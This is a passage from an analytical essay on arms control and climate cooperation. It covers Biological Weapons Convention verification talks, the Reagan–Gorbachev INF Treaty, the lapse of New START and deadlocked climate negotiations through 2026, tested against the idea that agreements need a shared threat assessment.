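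Experts could still reasonably disagree about how reliable biological weapons would be, because nobody had fought a modern war with them. In 1971, they could also only guess at the military value of genetic engineering. More research might have narrowed these disagreements, but it could also have made the weapons more attractive by showing that they worked.

The governments did not agree on whether germ weapons were an asset or a liability, or on whether the other side had really given them up. The value of germ weapons to a state depends on its strategy and on what other weapons it has. UN experts on disease could not establish whether a rival had kept its germ weapons.

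The case also shows a limit to Haas's theory, because shared scientific understanding was not enough to make experts in rival states allies. Meselson and Ovchinnikov both understood where biology was heading, and both had access to powerful people. Meselson used that access to argue for abandoning biological weapons, while Ovchinnikov used his to argue for building better ones. They shared many causal beliefs but had no common policy aim, so they did not belong to one epistemic community.

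The Soviet program gives some support to the precondition thesis. Moscow and Washington disagreed about the value of biological weapons, and the Soviet Union, which valued them, cheated. If Smirnov's sceptical colleagues had prevailed, the two governments would have agreed, and the Soviet Union might well have complied. But effective inspection, if it had been possible, might also have secured compliance without changing Soviet minds. The convention had neither a shared assessment nor effective inspection behind it, so the case cannot show which of the two was necessary.

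### Verification from 2001 to 2026

The revelations about the Soviet and Iraqi programs persuaded many governments that the convention needed a way to check compliance. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in the 1990s. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that the draft's visits and declarations would not catch a determined cheat and would expose defensive research and companies' secrets.

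Smaller measures followed, including a small support unit that members agreed to set up in 2006. Members also exchange annual declarations about their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but nobody checks these declarations. Suresh reports that more than half of the members took part in 2022 and 2023, a record. The complaint procedure went unused until 2022, when Russia accused the United States of supporting germ weapons work in Ukraine. The Security Council voted down Russia's request for an investigation.

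Later that year the members created a working group to strengthen the convention, with compliance and verification among its seven subjects. The group was also to design two permanent bodies, one to review new science and one to promote international cooperation. All its decisions require consensus. Russia and Iran had objected to parts of the text in the sessions before August 2026, and in August the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. At one point the United States and Iran both asked for more time to study a proposal on declarations.

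CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by the end of the August session negotiators had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft, including almost all the points on what future discussions of verification might cover. None of it binds anyone unless the members accept the whole document. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal the process "risks imploding". Some delegates were already wondering whether a different forum might serve better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the reports for CBW Events, thought the Geneva Protocol would be an obvious choice.

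The group's tenth and last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. In a video message reported in The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres told members that the convention still had no way to verify compliance, and that AI and biotechnology were making the means to develop biological weapons easier to obtain. The draft before them would set the terms for further talks on verification but would not provide for laboratory inspections.

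## Reagan, Gorbachev and the elimination of intermediate-range missiles

In December 1987, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It was the first treaty to eliminate a whole class of nuclear weapons. It also let each side inspect the other's missile bases and factories. By contrast, the Biological Weapons Convention, which both countries had signed fifteen years earlier, had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it. Reagan and Gorbachev both wanted to abolish nuclear weapons altogether, but most of Reagan's officials thought abolition was dangerous.

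The dispute over these missiles began in 1976, when the Soviet Union started to deploy the SS-20, which could reach all of Western Europe. In 1979 NATO offered to negotiate and threatened to station American Pershing II and cruise missiles in Europe if the talks failed. In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped the missiles it had already deployed. Moscow refused, and the American missiles began to arrive in November 1983.

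### What Reagan believed and who disagreed

Reagan opposed nuclear weapons as early as 1945. Lettow (2006), in *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, describes how he planned to read a poem at an anti-nuclear rally in Hollywood that December, until his film studio stopped him. As president he called for abolition about 150 times. He said the same in private. Wilson (2025), in *Power and Peril in Reagan's Last Cold War Chapter*, quotes the minutes of a secret meeting in December 1984, which record that the president's "goal is the total elimination of nuclear weapons". Wilson, a State Department historian who spent years compiling such records, had at first doubted that Reagan meant it, but the documents changed his mind.

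Reagan also rejected mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither superpower would attack because a war would destroy both, calling it "the craziest thing I ever heard of". In March 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a program to research ways of shooting down missiles from space. He reasoned that if both sides had a working defence, their missiles would be useless and they could safely give them up, so he offered to share the technology with Moscow.

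Hardly any of Reagan's advisers agreed with him about nuclear weapons. Fischer reports in *Nuclear Abolitionism, the Strategic Defense Initiative, and the 1987 Intermediate Nuclear Forces* that most of them thought nuclear weapons had kept the peace since 1945. Alexander Haig, his first secretary of state, talked him out of sending the Soviet leader a letter about a world without them. Haig's successor, George Shultz, learned of SDI two days before the public did. Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger liked SDI, but the idea of sharing it alarmed him.

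Lettow names Shultz as the only senior official who sympathised with abolishing nuclear weapons, but Fischer notes that in late 1983 Shultz had given Reagan a paper defending mutual assured destruction. By January 1986 he was telling his staff to work on abolition because the president wanted it and because only its missiles made the Soviet Union a superpower. He may have acted more out of loyalty to Reagan than out of conviction.

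### Gorbachev's plan of January 1986

On 14 January 1986, Gorbachev wrote to Reagan proposing to abolish all nuclear weapons by the year 2000. The two superpowers would first halve their long-range weapons and remove their medium-range missiles from Europe. Britain, France and China would join from 1990, and the last weapons would be eliminated between 1995 and 1999. The plan also required an end to nuclear tests and a ban on weapons in space, which would have stopped SDI.

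Gorbachev and Reagan were each serious about a proposal that some of their own officials had meant for show. The Soviet officials who drafted Gorbachev's plan thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse it, according to the National Security Archive (2016). If Washington did accept, the Soviet Union would still have the larger conventional army. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the peace movement, writes in Boston Review that one American arms control official described Reagan's zero option as a way to make sure the talks failed, though others denied this.

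Weinberger did not want to make a new offer in reply. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the arms control agency, called the plan "largely propaganda", and by Shultz's account the Pentagon's Richard Perle called the president's dream of a nuclear-free world "a disaster, a total delusion". Reagan asked why they should wait until 2000. He wrote in his diary that if the plan was a publicity stunt, working out the details would expose it.

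The allies were mostly hostile too. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, called the plan dangerous. Of the European governments consulted, only West Germany's supported both abolition and the removal of medium-range missiles from Europe. Reagan's reply of 22 February endorsed the goal of abolition, but his negotiators made a new offer only on medium-range missiles. Gorbachev, who had waited more than five weeks, concluded that Washington did not take him seriously.

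### The summit at Reykjavik

Gorbachev asked for a quick meeting to get the talks moving, and he and Reagan met in Iceland on 11 and 12 October 1986. Blanton and Savranskaya use the records of both governments in *Reykjavik*. Before leaving Moscow, Gorbachev told his aides that without compromise "we will be pulled into an arms race beyond our power". He arrived with large concessions, offering to halve all long-range weapons, including the heavy missiles in which the Soviet Union was far ahead, and no longer asking for British and French missiles to count against the American total.

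In the last session Reagan suggested getting rid of all nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev answered, "We can do it." They discussed finishing by 1996. But Gorbachev insisted that work on SDI stay in the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused.

Reagan saw SDI as similar to the gas masks people kept after governments banned poison gas. It would protect everyone if a madman hid a few missiles. Gorbachev feared that the United States could strike first from behind such a shield, or from space. Similar reasoning lay behind the 1972 treaty on missile defence. When Reagan again offered to share the technology, Gorbachev replied that the Americans would not even share milking machines. Georgi Arbatov, a Soviet adviser, had told the American negotiator Paul Nitze overnight that accepting the offer would take "an exceptional level of trust". The summit ended without an agreement.

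### What the experts disputed

Experts in the two countries were closer on SDI than their leaders were. Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, who advised Gorbachev on technology, argued that the Soviet Union could defeat a space shield at a fraction of its cost, for example with decoys and extra missiles. Soviet scientists knew the difficulties because they had considered a similar system in the late 1970s. In Washington, Fred Hoffman, who had led a Pentagon study of SDI, wrote in 1986 that success in defending the whole country was "very distant in terms of time". A panel of the American Physical Society concluded in 1987 that judging whether laser weapons could work for this purpose would take at least another decade of research.

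Gorbachev had heard this advice before Reykjavik. In March 1986 he told the Politburo that it was "time to stop being scared" of SDI, and a week before the summit he said that cuts in long-range weapons should not depend on the question of space. But he then let the summit fail over SDI. He told Reagan that if he allowed tests in space, "they will call me a fool", and afterwards complained to the Politburo that his generals were hissing. Fischer cites a 1993 investigation that confirmed the Pentagon had a program to feed the Kremlin false information about SDI, although nobody has shown that the program affected Gorbachev's decision.

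Scientists also disagreed about nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and chill the planet. In December 1983 five American scientists, including Carl Sagan, published calculations in the journal *Science* suggesting that a large nuclear war could keep inland temperatures far below freezing for months. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out the warming effect of the oceans. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model, found much milder cooling, and argued that a global apocalypse was very unlikely.

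Both leaders took the theory of nuclear winter seriously while scientists were still arguing about it. Reagan mentioned it in a newspaper interview in 1985, and Gorbachev later said that it had been a great stimulus to act. But the Pentagon told Congress in 1985 that the findings strengthened the case for deterrence and for SDI. Officials who accepted that nuclear war might ruin the climate could use that risk to argue either for abolishing nuclear weapons or for building missile defenses.

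The third dispute was over whether a world without nuclear weapons would be stable. Hiding ten extra warheads gains a state almost nothing when each side has 10,000, but those ten could win a war if nobody else had any. A missile defence can reduce that danger, but it also protects a cheating state from retaliation by any other state with hidden weapons. Reagan stressed the first effect, and Gorbachev feared something like the second.

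After Reykjavik, Reagan ordered the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA to study a smaller step, eliminating long-range ballistic missiles within ten years. Wilson describes their objections, many of which became public only in 2025. The army chief wanted about $180 billion to modernise the ground forces in time. The navy chief warned that Soviet attack submarines, which spent much of their time guarding missile submarines, would be free for other missions. The CIA added that Britain and France would oppose the plan, and that China would lose its only deterrent if it joined. In April 1987 the Joint Chiefs concluded that the United States could make the change by 1996 with no extra risk or with no extra cost, but not both.

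These were mainly judgments about strategy and money, which no physicist could have settled. If the precondition thesis had required agreement on them, even the American government would not have met the requirement, because it was itself divided.

### Untying the package

At Reykjavik, Gorbachev offered his concessions as a single package that depended on limits to SDI. Within three weeks he was ready to allow some tests outside the laboratory, but the Americans would not discuss this when his foreign minister took it to Vienna in November. On 28 February 1987 he "untied the package" and offered to negotiate on medium-range missiles separately. In July he gave up the 100 warheads that each side would have kept outside Europe.

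The two leaders signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987, and the Senate approved it in May 1988 by 93 votes to 5. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet.

As in 1963 and 1972, leaving out the disputed subject made a treaty possible. This time the disagreement itself may have helped. Gorbachev could leave SDI out because his scientists told him it would not work, while Reagan valued the treaty partly because he expected to keep SDI and believed it would work. If both had been sure that SDI would succeed, Gorbachev would have had a strong reason to keep insisting on limits.

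Cuts in long-range weapons took longer. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which Gorbachev signed with President George H. W. Bush in July 1991, limited each side to 6,000 strategic warheads, down from about 12,000 for the United States and 10,000 for the Soviet Union in 1985. In *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat*, von Hippel (2026) estimates that the two countries' stockpiles of all kinds fell from about 60,000 warheads in 1986 to about 8,000 in 2018. The collapse of the Soviet Union accounts for part of that decline, since Bush withdrew most American short-range weapons for fear that control of Soviet weapons would be lost.

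### Letting inspectors in

For forty years Moscow had treated most foreign inspection as spying, but in July 1986 Velikhov arranged for an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, to set up seismic stations around the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. Seismologists had argued since 1959 over how to estimate the size of an explosion from its tremors, and instruments that close let them measure how the local rock carried the signal. The American government was not a party to the arrangement, and the stations did not monitor missiles. But the stations showed that Soviet officials would accept foreign instruments and operators near one of their most secret sites.

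The INF Treaty went much further, requiring each country to declare how many missiles it had and where, and to let the other's inspectors check the figures. Inspectors watched the missiles being destroyed and could return to declared sites at short notice. Each side's inspectors also lived for 13 years outside one of the other's missile factories, at Votkinsk in the Urals and Magna in Utah. Votkinsk still made a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20, so the Americans could X-ray what left the factory.

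A complete ban was easier to check than a limit would have been. If each side could keep 100 missiles, inspectors who found one would need to know how many others that side had to tell whether it was over the limit. Under the INF Treaty, a single missile found after the elimination deadline was a violation.

The negotiators also exempted the missiles' nuclear charges from destruction, which would have been the hardest part to inspect. Reagan's directive of February 1986 originally called for destroying missiles "and warheads", but officials replaced the page with one that said "agreed support equipment". Under the treaty, each side removed and kept the nuclear charge before destroying a missile, so neither had to show the other how its bombs worked.

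Once Moscow accepted inspection, some of the resistance came from Washington. Blanton and Savranskaya write that the American military's objections to on-site inspection delayed START until 1991. This fits Coe and Vaynman's argument that states fear what inspectors may learn, even when they have nothing illegal to hide. Inspection was acceptable in 1987 partly because both sides were eliminating all their intermediate-range missiles, so the missiles' locations would soon be of little use to an attacker.

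### Whether the leaders shared a threat assessment

In November 1985, at their first summit in Geneva, Reagan and Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Both meant it, and they agreed on how serious the danger was but not on its cause. Reagan blamed the doctrine that left both countries defenceless, as well as Soviet expansion. Gorbachev blamed the arms race, which he thought SDI would extend into space. The Geneva statement was therefore not a shared threat assessment.

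The sentence is also too broad to guide action. People who believed in mutual assured destruction could endorse it, since their whole case for keeping nuclear weapons was that they made war unthinkable.

The two sides also saw the missiles differently. Gorbachev called the Pershing II "a gun pressed to our temple" because it could reach Soviet territory in minutes. NATO governments feared the SS-20s enough to accept American missiles despite enormous protests. In Harvard Griffin GSAS's *How the US and Soviet Union Pulled Back from the Brink of War*, General Lee Denson, who ran the Pentagon's arms control staff, says the treaty was a bad military bargain for the United States because it exchanged accurate missiles for inaccurate ones. But he now thinks it was right, because it convinced Gorbachev that the Americans did not intend to attack. Each side scrapped its own missiles to get rid of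 the other's, so the treaty was an incompletely theorised agreement, in which the parties accept the same terms for different reasons.

A defender of the precondition thesis could reply that all of this happened only because both leaders dreaded nuclear war so much. That is probably true of Reykjavik but less clear for the INF Treaty. The treaty removed only a small part of the two arsenals, and leaders with ordinary views on deterrence might also have signed it.

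### Four explanations and what they predict

Historians disagree about why the two governments signed the treaty. Reykjavik is a useful test of their explanations because the leaders agreed on the goal there but still failed to reach a deal.

| Explanation | What it predicts at Reykjavik | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Reagan's conviction | Reagan accepts abolition but will not trade away SDI | Why the treaty came in 1987, when his views had not changed |
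| Gorbachev's choices and Soviet economic strain | Gorbachev makes large concessions | Why he turned down cuts that would have eased the strain |
| The peace movement | Both leaders want a deal to show the public | Why both went home without one |
| Soviet scientists with Western contacts | Gorbachev does not let SDI block a deal | Why he did, although he had heard their advice |

Lettow and Fischer emphasise Reagan's conviction, which fits the Reykjavik summit best. An ordinary president would have rejected abolition or bargained with SDI, and Reagan did neither. But he wanted the same things in October 1986 and December 1987, while the Soviet position changed, so his beliefs cannot explain why only the second meeting produced a treaty.

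Economic strain helps explain why Gorbachev was in a hurry. Lettow and Reagan thought the American military build-up had created the pressure. Kieninger, who has studied Shultz's diplomacy, argues more narrowly that Moscow would not give up its SS-20s until NATO had deployed its own missiles in Europe. This is persuasive, since before 1983 the Soviet Union would have been trading real missiles for planned ones. Fischer disputes the broader claim about the build-up. She argues that Soviet leaders already wanted to end the arms race, and that SDI made this harder by giving their hard-liners an argument. The Soviet economy was also no healthier in February 1987 than it had been the previous October, so strain alone cannot explain the timing.

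Wittner credits the peace movement. Reagan recalled that the zero option came from "the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe", and Congress would not pay for new missiles unless the administration also negotiated. According to notes of a Politburo meeting in February 1987, Gorbachev described negotiating on medium-range missiles separately from other arms issues as a response to world public opinion. Public pressure therefore does much to explain why these missiles were under negotiation and why neither government could easily withdraw its offer. It explains less well why Reagan rejected a popular deal at Reykjavik three weeks before congressional elections.

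In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista traces Soviet restraint to scientists such as Velikhov and Sagdeev, who had long worked with American colleagues. He argues that the centralised Soviet system made it hard for outsiders to reach the leader, but that those who did could change policy quickly. In February 1987 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, just back from internal exile, told a Moscow conference that SDI was "a Maginot Line in space", a reference to the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. The American physicist von Hippel, who visited Sakharov the night before the speech, reports that the KGB recorded their conversation and translated it for Gorbachev. Two weeks later Gorbachev dropped his demand that any agreement on intermediate-range missiles be tied to limits on SDI.

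The timing is suggestive, but Velikhov and Sagdeev had made the same argument for years. Their advice seems to have given Gorbachev a good reason to drop the demand once he had seen at Reykjavik that Reagan would not give way. His aide Anatoly Chernyaev recalled that Gorbachev also began to trust Reagan after the summit and never again spoke of him in private as he had before. The scientists resemble Haas's epistemic community, since they worked across borders and changed how one government saw its interests. But they did not need to persuade the American government that SDI was useless, and Reagan went on believing in it.

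### Why a hawk could sell the treaty

Reagan's harshest critics at home were on his own side. The Conservative Caucus, an activist group, ran advertisements calling the treaty appeasement, and Shultz told Reagan that the real opposition was all Republican. Only five senators voted against it. Jimmy Carter, a Democrat with a softer reputation, had signed a strategic arms treaty in 1979 that the Senate never voted on, though the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan was a major reason for that.

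The economists Alex Cukierman and Mariano Tommasi offered a formal explanation in 1998. Voters cannot easily judge a treaty, so they judge it partly by who signed it, and they have more reason to trust it if the signer is a hawk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 100 possible deals are good for the country. A dove would sign all 50 good deals and 40 of the bad ones, so a deal signed by a dove has about a 56 per cent chance of being good. A hawk would sign 40 of the good deals and 5 of the bad ones, which raises the chance to about 89 per cent.

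Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested the idea on Americans in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019). In their survey experiments, respondents read about a president with a hawkish or dovish record who either did or did not make a conciliatory move towards a rival. Conciliation did less political damage to hawks than to doves. Respondents had more confidence in the policy when a hawk pursued it, and they tended to see conciliatory hawks as moderates. Hawks kept this advantage even when the rival did not respond well. But the president was imaginary, and the experiments did not include the advertisements and hostile senators that Reagan faced.

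In this account, voters need not share or even understand the rival's view of the danger. But a hawkish reputation creates distrust abroad. Fischer argues that Reagan's early rhetoric and military build-up made Moscow doubt his sincerity about abolition, and Gorbachev did not believe the offer to share SDI.

### The end of the missile treaty and of New START

The INF Treaty outlasted both leaders' time in office and the Soviet Union. The right to inspect ended in 2001, when inspectors had finished their work. American officials later accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and by 2017 Russia was deploying it. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019. Von Hippel adds that the first Trump administration was also eager to match China's missiles, which the treaty had never covered. By then neither government valued the treaty as it had in 1987, and the personal trust between Reagan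 and Gorbachev could not sustain it.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia refused inspections in 2022 and suspended the treaty in February 2023, leaving what Albertson (2026) calls a "hollow shell". Vladimir Putin offered to keep the numerical limits for a year after the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider, 2026) argues that the United States was right to refuse because the offer included no means of verification. President Trump wanted a new agreement involving China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026).

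Russia said it would stay within the old limits if the United States did. Christopher Yeaw of the State Department, asked whether there was a "gentlemen's agreement" to do so, said he knew of none. Such restraint could work for a while without a treaty, but without inspections each side would have to rely on its own satellites, which can count launchers much more easily than the warheads inside them.

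On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no date. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that China has consistently rejected three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) points out that the five permanent members of the Security Council used the same sentence in January 2022, 52 days before Russia invaded Ukraine. China has since expanded its arsenal to more than 600 warheads, and Trump has ordered the Pentagon to resume nuclear testing.

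The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal nuclear talks with the United States, with or without China, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

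## Climate change: strong consensus and weak cooperation

Reagan and Gorbachev scrapped missiles without agreeing on what made those missiles dangerous. Climate change is the opposite case. Governments have repeatedly approved a shared explanation of why the planet is warming since 1990, but the world now emits about 50% more greenhouse gas than it did then.

### How governments approve the science

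Few large scientific questions have produced stronger agreement than whether humans are causing climate change. In 2021 Mark Lynas and colleagues sampled 3,000 climate papers published since 2012 and found four that doubted human responsibility for the warming. Most of the papers took no explicit position, so surveys of scientists are a useful check. In the same year Krista Myers and colleagues reported that 91 per cent of 2,780 earth scientists attributed the warming mainly to human activity. Of the 153 they confirmed as climate experts, 98.7 per cent did. The consensus behind the ozone treaty of 1987 was weaker, because scientists had not yet explained the hole over Antarctica.

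A shared threat assessment also requires governments to agree, and the IPCC exists partly to bring about that agreement. Two UN agencies founded it in 1988, and nearly every government belongs to it. Volunteer scientists review the published research and write reports, and governments and outside experts comment on them. The authors then draft a short summary for policymakers, which government delegates review line by line. A sentence stays only if no government objects, and the authors can refuse any change that contradicts their chapters.

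| IPCC report | What governments approved on the cause of warming | Annual emissions (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | The warming so far could be natural | 38 (in 1990) |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases are likely to have caused most of it since about 1950 (at least a 66% chance) | 42 (in 2000) |
| 2013 | Human influence is extremely likely to be the main cause (at least 95%) | 53 (in 2010) |
| 2021 | Human influence is "unequivocal" | 59 (in 2019) |

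At a meeting in Madrid in 1995, delegates from two oil exporters, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, fought hard against the first sentence to attribute any of the warming to people. The meeting settled on the phrase "discernible human influence". By 2021, both countries had accepted wording that called human influence on the warming "unequivocal".

Governments agree less readily on who is responsible. In Berlin in 2014, they deleted figures showing countries' emissions by income group from a summary, because countries could have used them in bargaining over who should cut emissions. Approving a summary also does not commit a government to acting on it. In October 2018, the first Trump administration approved the summary of a report on warming of 1.5°C but said its approval did not mean it endorsed the findings. Two months later, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN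 climate conference "welcome" the same report.

Even so, the summaries meet the strict definition of a shared threat assessment better than anything the superpowers had on nuclear weapons. They cover the cause of the danger and its likely effects, and rival governments approved the wording.

### Emissions and pledges

A UN Environment Programme (UNEP) summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts global greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes, give or take 5.5 billion. (These totals count other greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.) That was slightly less than in 2024, but the difference is far smaller than the margin of error, and emissions from fossil fuels rose. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others added 7.2 billion.

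Each year UNEP compares what governments have pledged with what their temperature goals would require. The table gives cuts from the 2025 level.

| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges, if governments keep all of them | 5 to 8% | 11 to 15% |
| Path that probably keeps warming below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Path that exceeds 1.5°C but returns to it by 2100 | 18% | 45% |

Even on the most generous reading of governments' pledges, emissions in 2035 would be 6 billion tonnes above the 2°C path and 16 billion above the 1.5°C path. UNEP has concluded that warming will now exceed 1.5°C by more than a tenth of a degree. Warming would reach 2.6°C by 2100 if governments kept their pledges and 2.8°C under current policies, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026).

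### What four agreements required

| Agreement | What states had to do | If they failed |
|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention, 1992 | All report their emissions; rich countries "aim" to return to 1990 levels by 2000 | Nothing |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Industrialised countries cut emissions to an average of 5% below 1990 levels in 2008 to 2012 | Make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period |
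| Copenhagen Accord, 2009 | Those that wish to join register a voluntary pledge | Nothing |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | All submit a pledge every five years, take steps towards it and report progress | A committee offers advice but cannot punish |

Kyoto was the only one of the four to set binding limits on emissions. In July 1997, before negotiators had finished it, the American Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would bind the United States but not developing countries. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol anyway and never asked the Senate to approve it. In 2001 President George W. Bush rejected it as "fatally flawed in fundamental ways". In the same speech he accepted that greenhouse gases had increased largely because of human activity, but said that nobody knew how much of the warming was natural. He also objected to the protocol's cost to the American economy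 and to its exemption of China and India.

A country could also easily escape the penalty for missing a Kyoto target by declining to take on a target for the next period. Canada, which was far over its limit, left the protocol altogether. According to a 2016 study by Igor Shishlov and colleagues, all 36 countries that took full part complied, nine of them by buying credits from others. But global emissions still rose steeply, and Russia and its neighbours met their targets largely because their industries had collapsed in the early 1990s, before the protocol was written.

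At Copenhagen in 2009, a small group of leaders, including those of the United States and China, wrote a short accord of voluntary pledges. A handful of governments objected, so the conference "took note" of the accord rather than adopting it. The Paris Agreement made voluntary pledges permanent and nearly universal. Each government must make a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, but it chooses the contents and breaks no law by missing the target. On the last day in Paris, American lawyers noticed that the text said rich countries "shall" set economy-wide targets. They had the word changed to "should" because a binding target might have required a vote in the Senate.

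Between 1997 and 2015, climate agreements came to cover many more countries but required much less of each. The ozone treaty had both wide membership and deep cuts, though it used trade restrictions to keep members in.

### Withdrawals and deadlock in 2025 and 2026

The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021, and left again on 27 January 2026. Its withdrawal from the 1992 UN climate convention is due to take effect in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). President Trump ordered that withdrawal on 7 January 2026 in a memorandum published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The memorandum also covered the IPCC and dozens of other bodies. For UN bodies, withdrawal means that the government stops taking part in them or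 funding them, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. American scientists can still write for the IPCC if another organisation nominates them.

The remaining governments have not cooperated smoothly without the United States. At the 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil, more than 80 countries asked for a plan to move away from fossil fuels. Oil producers objected, and the main decision did not mention fossil fuels. It did call for at least tripling the money for climate adaptation in poorer countries by 2035.

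The 2026 conference, COP31, ended in Antalya, Turkey, on 22 November without a main decision, for the first time since Copenhagen. The European Union, Britain, Panama and others rejected the final draft as too weak, according to allAfrica's *COP31 Cover Deal Collapses As EU and Others Reject Draft* (2026). Inquisitr's *COP31 climate talks fail as EU and vulnerable countries reject draft* (2026) reports that producers led by Saudi Arabia, and including Russia, had kept fossil fuels out of the draft.

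Accounts differ on who was to blame. Chatterjee and Kung's (2026) *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* faults the EU for threatening to walk out, and reports that many developing countries would have accepted the draft despite its weakness on finance. Chatterjee and Kung write for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *COP31 Ends Chaotically as Rich Nations Torpedo Climate Finance* also blames the oil states. Delegates agreed on 36 smaller items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. But the convention's members have never adopted a voting rule, so a few governments can block any decision. In Antalya, the members again failed to agree on how to take decisions.

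Governments also disagree about the scientific process. In October 2026 they failed for the sixth time to agree when the IPCC should publish its next three main reports, and they could not agree on a budget either. Many want all three reports before a formal review of progress in 2028, while India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among those who want some to come later, according to Carbon Brief's *Why a pivotal IPCC meeting in Ethiopia ended in ‘profound disappointment’* (2026). Vosooghi and Caparrós modelled a panel that decides for itself what to disclose, but the IPCC's member governments can delay the publication of its findings. They would have less reason to dispute the timetable if they thought the reports had no influence.

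### Four explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Free riding | Each country cuts only as far as it gains from its own cuts | Penalties for staying out |
| Conflict inside countries | Policy follows the strength of domestic winners and losers | Compensation for losers and stronger clean industries |
| Disputes over who should pay | Governments agree on goals but deadlock over shares and money | Transfers to poorer countries |
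| Uncertain tipping points | Countries promise enough but deliver too little | Precise warning of where the threshold lies |

Scott Barrett, who explained the ozone treaty by its payoffs, is a leading advocate of the free-riding account. Suppose, for illustration, that a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of harm worldwide, $10 of it to one country. That country will make cuts that cost it less than $10 a tonne but refuse those that cost $50, although the world would gain from both. In Marketplace's *Could ‘free riders’ derail climate talks?* (2015), Barrett complained that climate negotiations dealt with oceans and glaciers but ignored what social scientists know about self-interest. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would impose sanctions on countries outside it.

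In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue that the main struggle over climate policy is inside each country. Coal miners, oil companies and heavy industry lose from it, while makers of wind turbines and people exposed to floods gain. A government acts when the winners are stronger, whether or not other governments do the same.

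Governments that want the same result can still disagree about who should pay for it. The United States has produced about a quarter of all the carbon dioxide ever released from fossil fuels and China about 15 per cent, but China now emits far more each year, so each can choose the measure that makes the other responsible. At the 2024 UN climate conference in Baku, rich countries promised to lead in raising $300 billion a year for poorer ones by 2035. Developing countries had wanted $1.3 trillion, and India's delegate called the offer an "optical illusion". The dispute over payment explains much of the deadlock at conferences, but it doesn't explain why rich countries fall short of targets they set for themselves.

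Tipping points remain very uncertain. David Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the Greenland ice sheet would begin to collapse irreversibly at between 0.8 and 3°C of warming, so the world may already have passed the threshold or may be far from it. The threshold model and the experiments with poker chips suggest that a range this wide would destroy the incentive to cooperate. But unlike the students in Magdeburg, who pledged plenty and then failed to pay, governments have not pledged enough in the first place. Uncertainty about thresholds also hinders cooperation by making free riding worthwhile, so it supplements Barrett's explanation.

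### Free riding or politics at home

Aklin and Mildenberger tested the free-riding account against the historical record. They took it to imply that governments would match one another's efforts and do little until a treaty had dealt with free riders. They found weak evidence for either. Finland, Norway and Sweden taxed carbon in the early 1990s, before the Kyoto Protocol existed. After Bush rejected Kyoto, the EU went ahead and started its carbon market in 2005. When Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, no other country followed.

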